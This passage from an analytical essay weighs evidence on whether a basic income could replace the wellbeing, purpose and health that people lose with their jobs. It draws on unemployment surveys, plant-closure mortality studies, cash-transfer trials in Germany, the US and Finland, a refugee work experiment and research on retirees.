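| Life satisfaction, 0 to 10 | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Net affect over the whole day | 4.23 | 4.24 |
| Net affect while socialising | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| Net affect while watching television | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Net affect while working | 2.7 | n/a |
| Time spent socialising | 53 minutes | 1 hour 42 minutes |

The unemployed were more than two points less satisfied with their lives than the employed, yet their days felt just as good on average because two effects cancelled out. They enjoyed most activities less than workers did, and Knabe and colleagues estimate that this "saddening effect" alone would lower their net affect by 0.45. But work was one of the least pleasant parts of workers' days, and the unemployed spent those hours on things they liked better, which raised their net affect by 0.46. On Sundays, when few people work, the employed felt better than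 the unemployed.

When people rate their life satisfaction, they compare their life with a standard, and for most people that standard still includes a job, partly because of the social norm to work. Knabe and colleagues suggest that unemployed people get used to their new routine without lowering the standard. In a later account, Hoang and Knabe write that most unemployed people can enjoy their days but remember that they have no job when someone asks them to reflect on their lives. In British time-use data, Hoang and Knabe found that the unemployed enjoyed the average day slightly more than workers did.

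The German comparison has limits. Only about 15% of the unemployed people whom interviewers approached took part, and the unemployed group was six years younger and much less educated than the employed group. They had also been out of work for a long time, so the survey missed the first weeks after a dismissal, when mood may be at its worst. The comparison still matters for evaluating a basic income. The unemployed households had less than a third of the income of employed ones, but their average mood was no lower, so there was no gap in mood for extra cash to close. The unemployed did judge their lives to be worse.

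### How much income would offset a lost job?

To separate the loss of money from the loss of the job, economists take survey data on a large number of people and fit an equation such as:

life satisfaction = a + b ln(income) − d (if unemployed)

The constant a is a starting level. Using the logarithm of income, ln, means assuming that each doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, so going from 10,000 to 20,000 a year adds as much as going from 50,000 to 100,000. The number b measures how strongly satisfaction rises with income, and d is the gap in satisfaction between a worker and an unemployed person with the same income.

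Now suppose a man with income Y loses his job. Let k be the multiple of his old income that would leave him as satisfied as before:

a + b ln(Y) = a + b ln(kY) − d

Because ln(kY) equals ln(k) + ln(Y), this simplifies to b ln(k) = d, so k = exp(d/b).

If b = 0.5 and d = 1, round numbers chosen for illustration, then k is exp(2), or about 7.4. Someone who used to live on 30,000 a year would need roughly 222,000 to be as satisfied without a job. A basic income of 30,000 would leave them one point less satisfied than before on a scale from 0 to 10.

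The answer is very sensitive to b, as data from Berlin and Magdeburg show. Employed households there had 2,974 euros a month and unemployed ones 888. With b at 0.5, the difference in income explains 0.5 × ln(2,974/888), or about 0.6 of the 2.5 points between the groups, roughly a quarter. Offsetting the other 1.9 points would take 47 times the old income. With b at 1, income explains 1.2 points, nearly half the gap, and offsetting the rest would take 3.8 times the old income. This split is crude because it ignores differences in age, health and education, and the multiple varies too much with b to be a sound basis for policy.

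The multiple is not the level at which a basic income would begin to work, for several reasons. First, surveys probably understate b. A household's income in a single month is a noisy measure of its usual standard of living, and this noise makes the link between income and satisfaction look weaker than it is, which inflates k. Second, hardly anyone in these surveys receives seven times their old wage while unemployed, so the equation extrapolates to incomes for which there is almost no data.

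A more serious problem is that the equation treats d as fixed. This term measures the dissatisfaction of people who want a job and cannot get one, including worries about money that this month's income does not capture, such as whether the benefit will run out before the car needs replacing. If Fryer is right that poverty and an uncertain future cause most of the harm, a secure payment for life would reduce d, and the person would need a much smaller multiple. Choice matters too, since d comes mostly from people who had no say in being out of work. The median worker in Jacobs's survey would have left voluntarily for 80% of their salary, far less than 7.4 times.

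Critics of basic income can still cite this research, because lost income explains only part of the harm of unemployment. Knabe and colleagues note that unemployed people are less satisfied with their lives than employed people with similar incomes, health and social contacts. Lost income could explain all of the harm only if income had an implausibly large effect on life satisfaction.

### Deaths and lost earnings

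Lost income may explain more of the deaths. According to Aldenhoff (2014), Sullivan and von Wachter calculated that permanent losses of income could account for 50–75% of the effect of displacement on mortality. If that is right, a payment that replaced all the lost income for life would prevent half to three-quarters of the extra deaths. But a steelworker whose earnings never recover has probably also spent long periods without work and ended up in a job he likes less. Some of the effect attributed to lost income may therefore come from these other harms, which a payment would not undo.

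Comparing countries also raises doubts about a purely financial explanation. *The unequal consequences of job loss across countries* (Bertheau et al., 2023) found that displaced workers in Italy, Spain and Portugal earn around 30% less than before, while Scandinavian workers lose much less. Denmark also has a strong welfare system, yet the increase in deaths among Danish men in the year they were displaced was within the range found for displaced workers in Pennsylvania. The comparison is loose because the Danish and Pennsylvanian studies cover different workers and periods, but it suggests that lost income is less likely to explain deaths soon after a closure than deaths many years later.

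### How much do benefits help?

*Job loss, wealth and depression during the great recession* (Riumallo-Herl et al., 2014) followed workers aged 50 to 64 in the United States and 13 European countries between 2006 and 2010. After an unexpected workplace closure, depression scores rose by 28.2% among the Americans and 7.5% among the Europeans. In the United States, the increase was considerably larger for people with little wealth than for people with savings. In Europe, wealth made no detectable difference, which is consistent with public benefits protecting Europeans in the way that savings protect Americans.

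This comparison is good evidence that a safety net reduces the psychological harm, but not that it removes most of it, as is often argued. The size of the benefit is doubtful. The American estimate is very imprecise and could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 48%. When Riumallo-Herl and colleagues looked at job loss for any reason, the gap nearly disappeared, with increases of 4.8% in the United States and 3.4% in Europe. The two also differ in ways other than their benefits. For example, many Americans lose their health insurance with their job, and a basic income would not necessarily replace it.

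Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems. Chan and colleagues cite research on American states, which set their own levels of unemployment benefit. Where benefits were more generous, unemployment lowered people's ratings of their own health less and raised the risk of suicide less. Being jobless may be easier in those states for other reasons too, but American states share a federal government and a broadly similar culture, so this is stronger evidence that lost income causes some of the harm than the contrast with Europe is.

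Several smaller studies also support Fryer's view. *Preventing depression in high-income countries*, a systematic review, includes a Belgian study of nearly 12,000 adults in which growing financial strain was associated with more depression but becoming unemployed was not. *Wealth and depression*, a review of research on savings and mental health, cites an American study in which older people with below-average wealth were still more depressed four and six years after losing a job, while wealthier people were not. The review's other evidence is mixed. One study found that wealth was related to depression after job loss among white Americans but not among African Americans, and another found no significant relationship.

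The state of the local economy may matter as well. An American study of closures between 1994 and 2002, also in the review of depression research, found no increase in depressive symptoms, unlike the study from the years around the 2008 recession. Jobs were easier to find in the earlier period, which could explain the difference. The Danish data fit this explanation, since job loss raised mortality more where local unemployment was high. Losing a job could therefore do more harm in a future where work is scarce everywhere, though a generous basic income would spare people the money worries that Danish workers in depressed towns still had.

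None of these benefits was a basic income. Unemployment insurance runs out, usually pays less than the old wage and requires people to look for work. A permanent, unconditional payment could make people feel more secure, but a universal payment set below current benefits could leave some of the unemployed worse off. In Europe, job loss increased depression despite the safety net, and the studies don't show how much of that remaining harm a larger or more secure payment would remove.

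### When a whole town loses its work

Plant closures also harm people who never worked there, by emptying shops, lowering tax revenue and leaving fewer jobs for the next generation. In *Death by Robots*, O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani (2022) studied the spread of industrial robots across the United States between 1993 and 2007. Using differences in automation that local health could not have caused, they found that automation raised mortality among men and women aged 45 to 54. The extra deaths came from drug overdoses, suicide, homicide and heart disease, with the causes varying by age and sex.

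One additional robot per 1,000 workers led to about eight more deaths per 100,000 men in that age group and four more per 100,000 women, according to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. More generous Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and unemployment insurance reduced the effect on suicides and overdoses among middle-aged men. This suggests that income and health care can reduce automation's harm to a whole community, although these programmes did not eliminate it.

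Robots also take over dangerous jobs. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Giuntella, Stella and Wang, 2020) estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots cut work injuries by about 16%. But it also found more drug and alcohol deaths and more mental health problems in the American counties most exposed to robots. Much of this harm probably fell on people who had lost their jobs and so didn't benefit from the safer workplaces.

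The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton have made the best-known case that lost opportunity can kill. They argue that the long decline in prospects for Americans without a degree led to "deaths of despair" from drugs, alcohol and suicide. Findings by Venkataramani and colleagues in *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality* provide some support. Overdose deaths rose substantially in areas where car plants had closed, especially among white men of working age.

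The main objection to blaming job loss for overdose deaths is that the drug supply changed. Doctors began overprescribing opioids in the late 1990s, and fentanyl, a far more potent synthetic opioid, spread from 2013. *Causes of Excess Deaths in the US Compared With Other High-Income Countries* (2026) lists both changes as explanations, alongside lost factory jobs and automation. Supply explains the timing well, since factory towns had been losing jobs for decades before overdoses surged. It explains less well why deaths rose more in places that lost their plants than in similar places that kept them. The two causes can also reinforce each other, because easily available pills do more harm in a town where many people are out of work and in pain. If so, a basic income might reduce the demand for drugs, but it would not have stopped fentanyl from arriving.

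The robot study ends in 2007, before fentanyl spread, so fentanyl cannot explain its results, though prescription opioids could have made them worse. The study also covers factory workers, while the teachers, therapists and executives whose work is now exposed to AI mostly have more savings and education and are less concentrated in single-industry towns. The same number of lost jobs might therefore cause fewer deaths among them.

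Losing factory work also changed family life. In *When Work Disappears* (2019), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied American areas whose manufacturers faced growing foreign competition between 1990 and 2014. Where job losses reduced young men's earnings relative to women's, fewer people married and fewer had children, and a larger share of children grew up in poor single-parent homes. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions*, which surveys the causes of the overdose epidemic, counts research by the same economists among the better evidence that fewer job opportunities lead to more deaths.

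Equal payments to everyone would only partly reverse a change like that. Suppose a man earns 40,000 and a woman earns 30,000. His plant closes and he finds a job at 20,000. With a basic income of 12,000 each, he has 32,000 and she has 42,000. The payment makes him much less poor, and the couple could more easily afford a child. But he used to have a third more than she did and now has about a quarter less, so if his relative position was what made him attractive as a husband, the payment does little to restore it.

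## What have experiments with cash done for wellbeing and purpose?

When a plant closes, workers lose their jobs and wages together, so researchers can only estimate afterwards how much harm each loss did. A cash experiment changes people's income without changing their jobs. Researchers have run such experiments in Germany, the United States and Finland, and another in a refugee camp in Bangladesh compared cash directly with work. All of them bear on the critics' claim that cash cannot supply what people get from a job.

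### The German trial

In August 2020, Mein Grundeinkommen, a German organisation that supports basic income, and the research institute DIW Berlin invited the public to apply for a three-year trial. More than two million people registered. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025, updated March 2026) describes the results.

Participants had to live alone, be between 21 and 40, take home 1,100 to 2,600 euros a month and not be claiming benefits for long-term unemployment. The researchers chose people who lived alone so that each recipient would control the whole payment. About 94% of the participants had paid work.

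The researchers sorted applicants into groups of 32 who had given similar answers to a first survey, then randomly drew two winners from each of 53 groups. One extra winner brought the number of recipients to 107, and another 1,580 people served as controls. From 2021 to 2024, the recipients got 1,200 euros a month tax-free, which raised their household income by 46% to 110%.

Averaged over the three years, recipients' mental health improved by 0.306 SD compared with the controls, their sense of purpose by 0.250 SD and their life satisfaction by 0.426 SD. The life satisfaction figure combines a general question with questions about six areas of life, including income. The gain on the general question alone was 0.351 SD. Satisfaction with work and with social life also rose, but those gains could be due to chance.

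Most of these gains outlasted the payments. On an index that combines all three outcomes, recipients were ahead by 0.379 SD during the trial, 0.331 SD six months after it ended and 0.362 SD after 18 months. The exception was satisfaction with income. Recipients' lead on it halved during the trial, perhaps because they were getting used to the money, and afterwards was too small to distinguish from chance.

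The benefit outlasted the payments, but many recipients may still have had some of the money 18 months after the payments stopped. Recipients saved about 455 euros a month more than the controls. Someone who did that for three years and left the savings alone would have had about 16,000 euros when the payments ended.

Recipients also spent more on travel and leisure, and gave about 89 euros a month more to charity, friends and relatives. They spent 1.3 hours a week more with friends than the controls did and felt more in control of their lives, by 0.320 SD. They volunteered for 1.3 hours a week, compared with 0.9 for the controls, but this difference could be due to chance. Bohmann and colleagues suggest that these changes explain the gains in wellbeing. That is plausible, but the lottery randomly assigned only the money, so it can't show that the changes caused the gains.

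### How solid is the gain in purpose?

The result for purpose matters most to the critics' argument, but it is the least certain of the three. It comes from a single question about how meaningful people find their lives. Before the payments began, future recipients happened to score 0.132 SD lower on this question than the controls. The 0.250 SD figure compares how much each group changed, so it includes the closing of that gap. During the trial itself, recipients scored about 0.12 SD higher than the controls, a difference Bohmann and colleagues describe as only weakly significant.

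The most likely value is between 0.12 and 0.250. The 0.250 figure is probably too high, because a group that scores low partly through bad luck tends to recover without help. But the recipients did start behind, and the 0.12 figure isn't adjusted for that.

Just over half of the 0.250 difference in purpose comes from a fall among the controls, and the rest from a rise among recipients. The controls knew they had missed out on 43,200 euros, and disappointment might have made them answer more negatively. Bohmann and colleagues reply that disappointment should have lowered all their answers, but the controls' mental health hardly changed. This argument works well for the mental health result but less well for purpose, which did fall among the controls. Still, it would be odd for people to find their lives less meaningful for years because they lost a lottery.

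All these outcomes were also self-reported, in a trial paid for by supporters of basic income. The researchers had planned to measure cortisol, a stress hormone, in hair samples, but too few people provided usable ones. They had not preregistered the questionnaire measures they report instead, but they analysed every wellbeing question from the first survey, which left less room for picking favourable results. If recipients had been shading their answers to help the cause, they might also have expressed more support for basic income than the controls at the end of the trial, but they did not.

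### Did the German recipients stop working?

The payments do not appear to have led recipients to stop working, though only 107 people received them. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) used surveys and employers' reports to the social security system, and found the same employment rate among recipients and controls. Recipients were no more likely than controls to leave or change jobs. About 3% switched to part-time work, about 3% enrolled in training or education, and working time fell by about 1.3 hours a week.

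The trial could have missed a modest withdrawal from work, because its margin of error runs from a fall of 5 percentage points in employment to a rise of 5. The finding is therefore too uncertain to summarise as "no effect on work", as is often done. But the trial does rule out the mass resignation that some opponents of basic income predict, at least when the payment lasts three years.

That is reassuring about the cost of a basic income, but it limits what we can learn from the trial about purpose. Nearly all the recipients had a job when the payments began, and few gave it up. So the trial shows that money can help people with jobs find somewhat more meaning in their lives, but not that it can restore a sense of purpose to people who lost it along with their work.

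### The OpenResearch trial

The American trial run by OpenResearch was much larger, and its results were worse for supporters of basic income. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) compares 1,000 people who received $1,000 a month with 2,000 who received $50 a month, from November 2020 to October 2023. Participants were aged 21 to 40, lived in and around Dallas and Chicago or in nearby rural counties, and had household incomes of up to three times the federal poverty level. Household income averaged about $29,900 a year, so the larger payment raised it by around 40%.

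Recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely than controls to be in work, based on surveys combined with state earnings records. The estimated fall is 2.3 points using the surveys alone and 6.6 points using the records alone, though the records miss some gig and contract work. Recipients worked one to two hours a week less, and their partners cut their hours by about as much. Excluding the payments, recipients' incomes fell by about $1,800 a year on average.

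How recipients used the extra time bears on whether people will find purpose unaided. In phone diaries and surveys, the largest increase was in leisure. The researchers could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise, looking for work or self-improvement. Time spent with friends did not change noticeably. Recipients became more interested in starting a business but were not detectably more likely to start one, and their jobs were no better than those of the control group.

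Critics could say that premise 4 predicts this result, but the average recipient gained only an hour or two a week. Most people would spend an extra hour on the sofa or at a friend's house, whatever they would do if they didn't have to work, so the result is weak evidence of how they would fill forty hours.

The cash improved recipients' wellbeing, but only briefly. During the first year, recipients were more satisfied with their lives and with particular areas such as their standard of living, and had a better balance of pleasant and unpleasant feelings. By the second year these gains were small enough to be due to chance, and by the end recipients scored slightly below the controls, a difference that could also be due to chance. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in the same people's health. Stress and access to food improved a great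 deal at first, but these improvements faded, and mental health was no better after the first year. These measures cover how people feel and how they judge their lives, so they are only indirect evidence about sense of purpose.

Vivalt and colleagues note that they would have reached a different conclusion if they had stopped after a year. Many guaranteed income trials last only about a year.

### Why did the two trials differ?

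The trials had similar payments, ages and lengths, which makes the contrast hard to dismiss.

| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients and controls | 107 and 1,580 | 1,000 and 2,000 |
| Monthly payment | €1,200 | $1,000 (controls $50) |
| People in the household at the start | 1 | 3 on average |
| In work at the start | 94% | 58% |
| Effect on employment | None detected | Down 4.1 points |
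| Effect on weekly hours | Down about 1.3 | Down about 1.3 |
| Wellbeing in the third year | Still higher | No higher |

Bohmann and colleagues give the most weight to household size. A German recipient had 1,200 euros to spend as she liked, while $1,000 split equally among three people is $333 each. The Americans' spending looked as if they were sharing the money with their families, and few of them made the kinds of personal changes the Germans made.

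Sharing the money within a household would explain why the effect was small, but not why it faded. American recipients felt better in the first year, when their households were about the same size as in the third. Something else must have changed, and one possible explanation is the pandemic. Payments began in November 2020, when an extra $1,000 may have spared people an unusual amount of worry.

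Differences in saving fit the timing better. The Germans put aside more than a third of each payment, so their security kept growing. The Americans spent nearly all of theirs or used it to work less, and had little more to fall back on in the third year than in the first. If Fryer is right that poverty harms people by making the future uncertain, money saved should help for longer than money spent on this month's bills. The Germans could save because they started out better off, with jobs, average wealth of about 25,000 euros and public health insurance. The difference in saving would also explain why the poorer group gained less, even though economists usually expect the same amount of money to do more for someone who has little.

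Another explanation from Bohmann and colleagues is that the Americans lost some of Jahoda's latent benefits when they withdrew from work, which may have cancelled out the benefit of the cash. But too few recipients stopped working for this to explain much. If 4.1% stopped and each of them lost a full standard deviation of wellbeing, the average would fall by only 0.041 SD, about a tenth of the German gain. Hours also fell by about the same amount in both countries, and the German estimate for employment is too imprecise to rule out a fall as large as the American one.

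The German result is also unlikely to be pure luck. Its margin of error puts the effect on the combined index between about 0.23 and 0.53 SD, well above zero. But it is an outlier. Bohmann and colleagues cite several other trials in the United States and Canada that found no lasting improvement in mental health, and a study of Swedish lottery winners in which each $100,000 raised long-term life satisfaction by only 0.034 SD and left mental health unchanged. They argue that a monthly payment does more good than a lump sum because people can plan around it. That may be true, but it wouldn't explain why the German result differs from that of the American trial, which also paid monthly.

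Cash can therefore improve people's lives for years, and perhaps their sense of purpose, if it is generous, they control it and their basic needs are already covered, but it does not do so reliably. A permanent basic income might by design be generous and under recipients' control. Whether their basic needs were covered would depend on what else the state provided, and a basic income that replaced public health insurance or housing support could leave those needs unmet.

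### Finland paid people who had no job

Neither trial focused on people out of work, and the German one excluded the long-term unemployed. Finland's trial did focus on unemployed people. In 2017 and 2018, Kela, the country's social insurance agency, paid 560 euros a month to 2,000 people aged 25 to 58, chosen at random from those receiving basic unemployment benefits. Participation was mandatory, so the recipients were not self-selected.

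The payment was about equal to the benefit it replaced, but recipients no longer had to look for work and could keep the money if they found it. The experiment therefore tested the effect of making a payment unconditional far more than that of making people richer.

*Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Kanninen and Hämäläinen, 2021) found that Finland's basic income had little effect on employment, even though it greatly increased the financial gain from taking a job. Over the twelve months from November 2017, recipients worked about six days more than the controls. But in early 2018 the government tightened the rules for ordinary unemployment benefits, which affected more of the controls than the recipients, so it is hard to say which change caused the difference.

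Kela also surveyed both groups by telephone near the end of the experiment. Recipients rated their satisfaction with life at 7.3 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for controls, and reported less mental strain. About 31% of recipients and 20% of controls responded, but people who cite the survey as proof that basic income makes the unemployed happier tend to leave out these rates.

The lottery made recipients and controls similar as groups, but the people in each group who answered the telephone survey may still have differed. If the 69% of recipients who did not respond would have rated their lives at 6.5 on average, the average for all recipients would be 0.31 × 7.3 + 0.69 × 6.5, or about 6.75. The half-point lead would then disappear, provided the controls who answered were typical of their group. Nobody knows how the missing people would have answered, and Kela had no survey from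 before the experiment to check whether those who did answer had been happier from the start.

Even at face value, the half-point difference in the Finnish experiment is modest. In the German survey by Knabe and colleagues, unemployed people were about 2.5 points less satisfied than workers. The two studies come from different countries and years, but the comparison suggests that removing the conditions on unemployed people's benefits would close only a fraction of the gap. A larger payment might close more of it, but the Finnish experiment did not test one.

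### Work compared with equal cash

The experiment closest to the critics' question involved Rohingya refugees, who fled Myanmar for Bangladesh in 2017. They cannot legally hold jobs there, and only 11% of the participants had worked in the month before the experiment. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 745 refugees, by neighbourhood, to three groups for eight weeks.

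The first group worked about three days a week, walking around their part of the camp four times a day and recording on picture sheets what fifteen neighbours were doing. The job took about two and a half hours a day and paid 150 taka, or about 450 taka ($5.30) a week. The second group received 450 taka a week for answering a five-minute survey. The third received 50 taka for the same survey. Because the first two groups had equal incomes, any difference between them must come from the work.

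Hussam and colleagues combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, sense of control and sense of stability into one index. Compared with the third group, the index rose by 0.21 with work and by 0.06 with cash, though the cash effect could be due to chance. The gap between the two effects was large enough to rule out their being equal. Work reduced depression by 0.24 SD, while a year-long counselling programme for Rohingya mothers in the same camps had reduced it by 0.15 SD. Workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, where it is hard to fake a good result to please an interviewer. Cash did about as much as work for life satisfaction, so the advantage of work lay in the other measures.

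### Would they work for nothing?

At the end, the researchers unexpectedly offered the workers one more week of work and asked for the lowest wage they would accept. The offer was real, and almost everyone who said they wanted the work went on to do it. The results appear in several versions that seem to disagree. In the abstract of Hussam and colleagues' paper, 66% would give up cash payments to work for free. In the working paper's introduction, 69% were willing to work for no pay, and 77% of these would still do so if it meant giving up 200 taka (about $2.50) for answering a short survey.

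The 77% is a share of the 69% who would work unpaid, so about 53% of all the workers would turn down 200 taka, close to half their usual weekly wage, to work for nothing. The paper's section on labour supply gives slightly different figures, 70% and 55%. The main text does not show how the 66% was calculated, but it is closer to the share who would work unpaid than to the share who would turn down 200 taka to do it.

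That contrasts with Jacobs's survey, in which most workers in richer countries said they would quit their job in return for their present salary or less. The two results are consistent if the value of work depends on what people would do without it. The refugees reported about eight hours a day of what the researchers class as leisure, such as napping or sitting idle, so seven or eight hours of light work a week took up little time that they wanted to keep. A full-time worker in Birmingham who wants to quit has much more to gain from free time.

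### Why did the work help?

Hussam and colleagues looked for the source of the benefit and found little support for some of the obvious explanations. Giving half the participants a certificate that might help them get another job made no difference, so the benefit probably didn't come just from hope about their careers. A calendar showing the days they would work also made no difference. This is weak evidence against time structure as the explanation, since the job itself gave every worker some structure. The workers had more conversations, but on days when they weren't working.

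The best-supported explanation is that workers felt more valuable to their families. Participants ranked their own value to their family on a scale where 10 was the person who brought the most value. Workers ranked themselves 0.17 SD higher than people who received cash, partly because rankings fell in the cash group, though that fall was small enough to be chance. Women ranked themselves higher with either work or cash, while men ranked themselves higher with work and lower with cash. In an earlier version of the paper, Hussam and colleagues describe the benefits of work as concentrated among men. The family-value explanation is likely but not established, because the experiment did not vary family standing separately.

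If it is correct, it should worry supporters of basic income. Men in the camp still seem to have judged themselves by whether they earned, even though hardly anyone there had a job. But jobs had been scarce for only about two years, and the people there came from a socially conservative community and remembered earning a living. Two years is too short to show whether the norm of working would fade in a generation that had never expected jobs.

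The experiment also provides some of the best evidence for premise 4. Hussam and colleagues point out that the participants could have organised a similar activity for themselves but had not. One possible explanation is that counting your neighbours is pointless unless somebody wants the results. The workers had been told that the aid organisation wanted them, and it checked their sheets every week. If so, the workers benefited from being needed, which a payment cannot provide. But an unpaid role might have worked as well as a job, and the experiment had no group that volunteered from the start.

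The setting limits how far these findings carry over. The participants were very poor, 78% screened positive for depression, and many had lost relatives to violence. Eight weeks may be too short for the novelty of a job to wear off, or for people with cash to find a good use for it. The job was light, sociable and part-time, with a kind employer. A warehouse job with ten-hour shifts might have done much less. Hussam and colleagues rightly call their study a proof of concept. It shows that work can do more for people than the same money without work, in at least one place, but it doesn't show how much more work would do for a laid-off accountant in Ohio with a house, a car and access to evening classes.

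### Cash for some people and work for others?

Maximilian Kasy, who helped run the German trial, and Lukas Lehner, who worked with him on Austria's job guarantee experiment, use this kind of evidence to argue for both a basic income and a job guarantee. In *Welfare for the 21st century* (Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, 2026), they write that a basic income gives people autonomy and safety but does not by itself promote meaning, social inclusion, status or time structure. They think most people would benefit from autonomy and safety, while the long-term unemployed have more need of the other four.

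The claim about meaning seems to conflict with the German trial, in which recipients' sense of purpose rose. Both could be true if cash helps people make more of the sources of meaning they already have, such as a job they like or friends they rarely see. People with few such sources would then gain less. That fits the weak effect of cash in the camp, but nobody has tested it by giving the German payment to people who had been out of work for a long time.

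### What no trial has tested

No trial has paid a permanent income to everyone in a place where employers no longer want their labour. Permanence, universal coverage and the loss of jobs could each change the results, some perhaps for the better and others for the worse.

Permanent payments would probably give people more security, since they could plan for decades and would not need to save for when the money stopped. They would also make it safer to leave work. In the final year of the American trial, recipients took more steps to find a job, presumably because they knew the payments were about to end. Bohmann and colleagues accept that a longer programme might reduce work more than theirs did.

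A universal payment would change recipients' surroundings as well as their income. The German trial paid 107 people in a country of more than 80 million, too few to affect rents, wages or what neighbours think of someone without a job. Some of the recipients' satisfaction may have come from being better off than their friends, and they would lose that if their friends got the money too. But if their friends also had more free time, it would be easier to spend it together. Donors paid for the German trial and recipients' taxes did not go up, whereas recipients of a universal income might have to help pay for it through their taxes.

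The greatest difference between the trials and obsolescence is in income. The trials measured the effect of adding money to a life that was otherwise unchanged, but most people facing obsolescence would have less money and no job. The average German recipient took home about 1,940 euros a month before the trial and had about 3,140 during it. If her labour became obsolete and the state paid her the same 1,200 euros, she would have about 740 euros a month less than before the trial. The payment would have to be more than 60% higher just to restore her old income, and she would still have lost whatever else she got from the job.

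A pilot that paid workers displaced by AI would be a better test, and it could show whether cash protects their sense of purpose over a year or two. But most of them would still be living among people with jobs, and many could hope to get another job.

Alaska pays nearly all its residents a permanent yearly dividend from its oil fund. Bernhard and colleagues cite research that found the dividend had no effect on employment and raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. But the dividend was only $1,606 in 2019, according to Vivalt and colleagues, which is too little to live on, and jobs are available to Alaskans. People in the refugee camp, by contrast, had almost no one to sell their labour to. However, the law had shut them out of work that employers might have paid for, and the cash lasted eight weeks.

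## Why do retired people usually fare better than unemployed people?

Most retired people come closer to living on a basic income than anyone in a cash trial does. They have a pension that lasts for life and carries no duty to work, and few of them will ever have a job again. They also lack most of the latent benefits that Jahoda thought people need from a job. In the meta-analysis by Paul and colleagues, retired people scored about as far below workers on these benefits as unemployed people did, with the large exception of status.

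Yet more than 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives, a share that has been stable for decades, according to a review by Chan and colleagues of research on several groups that live without ordinary paid work. Americans aged 60 and over rate their lives at 7 or 8 out of 10, close to the national average, although their health and incomes have usually declined. If a government could reproduce whatever protects retired people, it might also protect people whose labour becomes obsolete.

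### How people adjust to retirement

*Profiling retirees in the retirement transition and adjustment process* (Wang, 2007) tracked the wellbeing of two samples of about 1,000 Americans each and found three patterns. According to Chan and colleagues, wellbeing hardly changed for about 70%, dipped and then recovered for about 25%, and improved steadily for about 5%, often after they left a stressful or unhappy situation. Wang found no group that stayed worse off. But the samples included only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring, which leaves out many who stopped work because of serious illness.

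Satisfaction surveys can also miss costs of retirement, such as a decline in memory and other mental abilities. Comparing retirees with workers cannot show that retirement causes this decline, because people whose memory is failing may retire early. Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis therefore compared countries with different pension rules, which don't depend on any individual's memory. They found that early retirement significantly reduced cognitive ability. Countries also differ in schooling and in the kinds of work people do, but Chan and colleagues say that later studies within the United States and Britain confirmed the effect.

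Retirees also lose a little of their sense of purpose on average, though this varies a good deal between jobs. People who leave physically demanding work with little autonomy often gain a sense of purpose. Many people find meaning in the jobs now exposed to AI, such as teaching and therapy, so the average retiree may be a poor guide to how much purpose those workers would lose.

### Does it matter who chose?

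Unemployed people by definition want a job, while most retirees decided to leave theirs. But between 20% and 30% of retirees feel that something forced them out, such as illness, a layoff or a relative who needed care. Chan and colleagues report that voluntary retirees have better physical and mental wellbeing than retirees who felt forced out, even when researchers compare people with similar health, incomes and former jobs.

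They say forced retirement does harm similar to that of unemployment, which is hard to reconcile with Wang's finding that no group stayed worse off. Both could be true if most forced retirees recover within a few years, or if the sickest of them died too soon to enter Wang's samples.

In a study included in the review, Lucia Ciciolla and colleagues found a similar pattern among mothers, who did best when their situation matched their wishes. Mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job were the worst adjusted, even compared with mothers who worked mainly because they needed the money and would rather have been at home.

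Some of the causation may run the other way, because a person who is unhappy for other reasons is more likely to say that she would rather be somewhere else, or to remember her retirement as forced. Still, the pattern appears in different countries and in groups with little else in common, so choice probably does matter.

A basic income would let people afford to leave jobs they dislike, but it would not help people who want a job to find one.

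### Retiring from unemployment

Some people become more satisfied when they retire even though they had little say in it, so choice cannot be the whole explanation. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) uses a German survey that interviews the same people every year. The paper compares about 2,100 people who retired from a job with about 700 who retired after at least two years of unemployment. All were 50 or older and none planned to work again.

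Their prediction came from a model by the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton. In the model, people's satisfaction depends partly on what they consume and how much leisure they have, and partly on whether they live up to what society expects of people like them. Call the second part I. Society expects people of working age to have a job and has no such expectation of people who have reached retirement age, so:

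I(working age, employed) = I(retirement age, not employed) > I(working age, not employed)

In this respect, therefore, an unemployed person gains by retiring even if their daily life doesn't change, while a worker who retires loses nothing.

| | Retired from a job | Retired from long-term unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction before retiring, 0 to 10 | 7.17 | 6.12 |
| Life satisfaction after retiring | 7.16 | 6.47 |
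| Share who became more satisfied | 31% | 43% |
| Share who became less satisfied | 31% | 27% |
| Change in household income, adjusted for household size | Down 3% | Up 6% |

The unemployed gained 0.35 points, which closed about a third of the gap between the groups. Their incomes rose slightly, but a 6% rise explains only 0.03 points if b in the earlier income equation is 0.5, or 0.06 points if b is 1. After Hetschko and colleagues adjusted for health, income and other differences, unemployed men still gained about 0.3 points. Women gained about as much only if they had also been unemployed earlier in life.

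Much of the remaining gap probably had little to do with the last spell of unemployment. The survey also covered the last year of work for 258 of the people who retired from unemployment. Their satisfaction averaged 6.31 in that year, 6.25 while they were unemployed and 6.61 in retirement. They were already less satisfied than other workers when they still had a job. The fall from 6.31 to 6.25 is surprisingly small. These people were 58 on average in their last year of work and may have seen the dismissal coming or treated it as the start of retirement, so their experience is a poor guide to losing a job at 35.

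Many unemployed people could not choose when to retire, because German rules obliged those on means-tested benefits to claim a pension as soon as they qualified. Hetschko and colleagues report in a summary of their results that the gain from retiring was even larger among people whose retirement was brought about by outside circumstances. Forced retirement thus seems to help unemployed people but harm people with jobs, which makes sense if the norm to work matters as well as choice.

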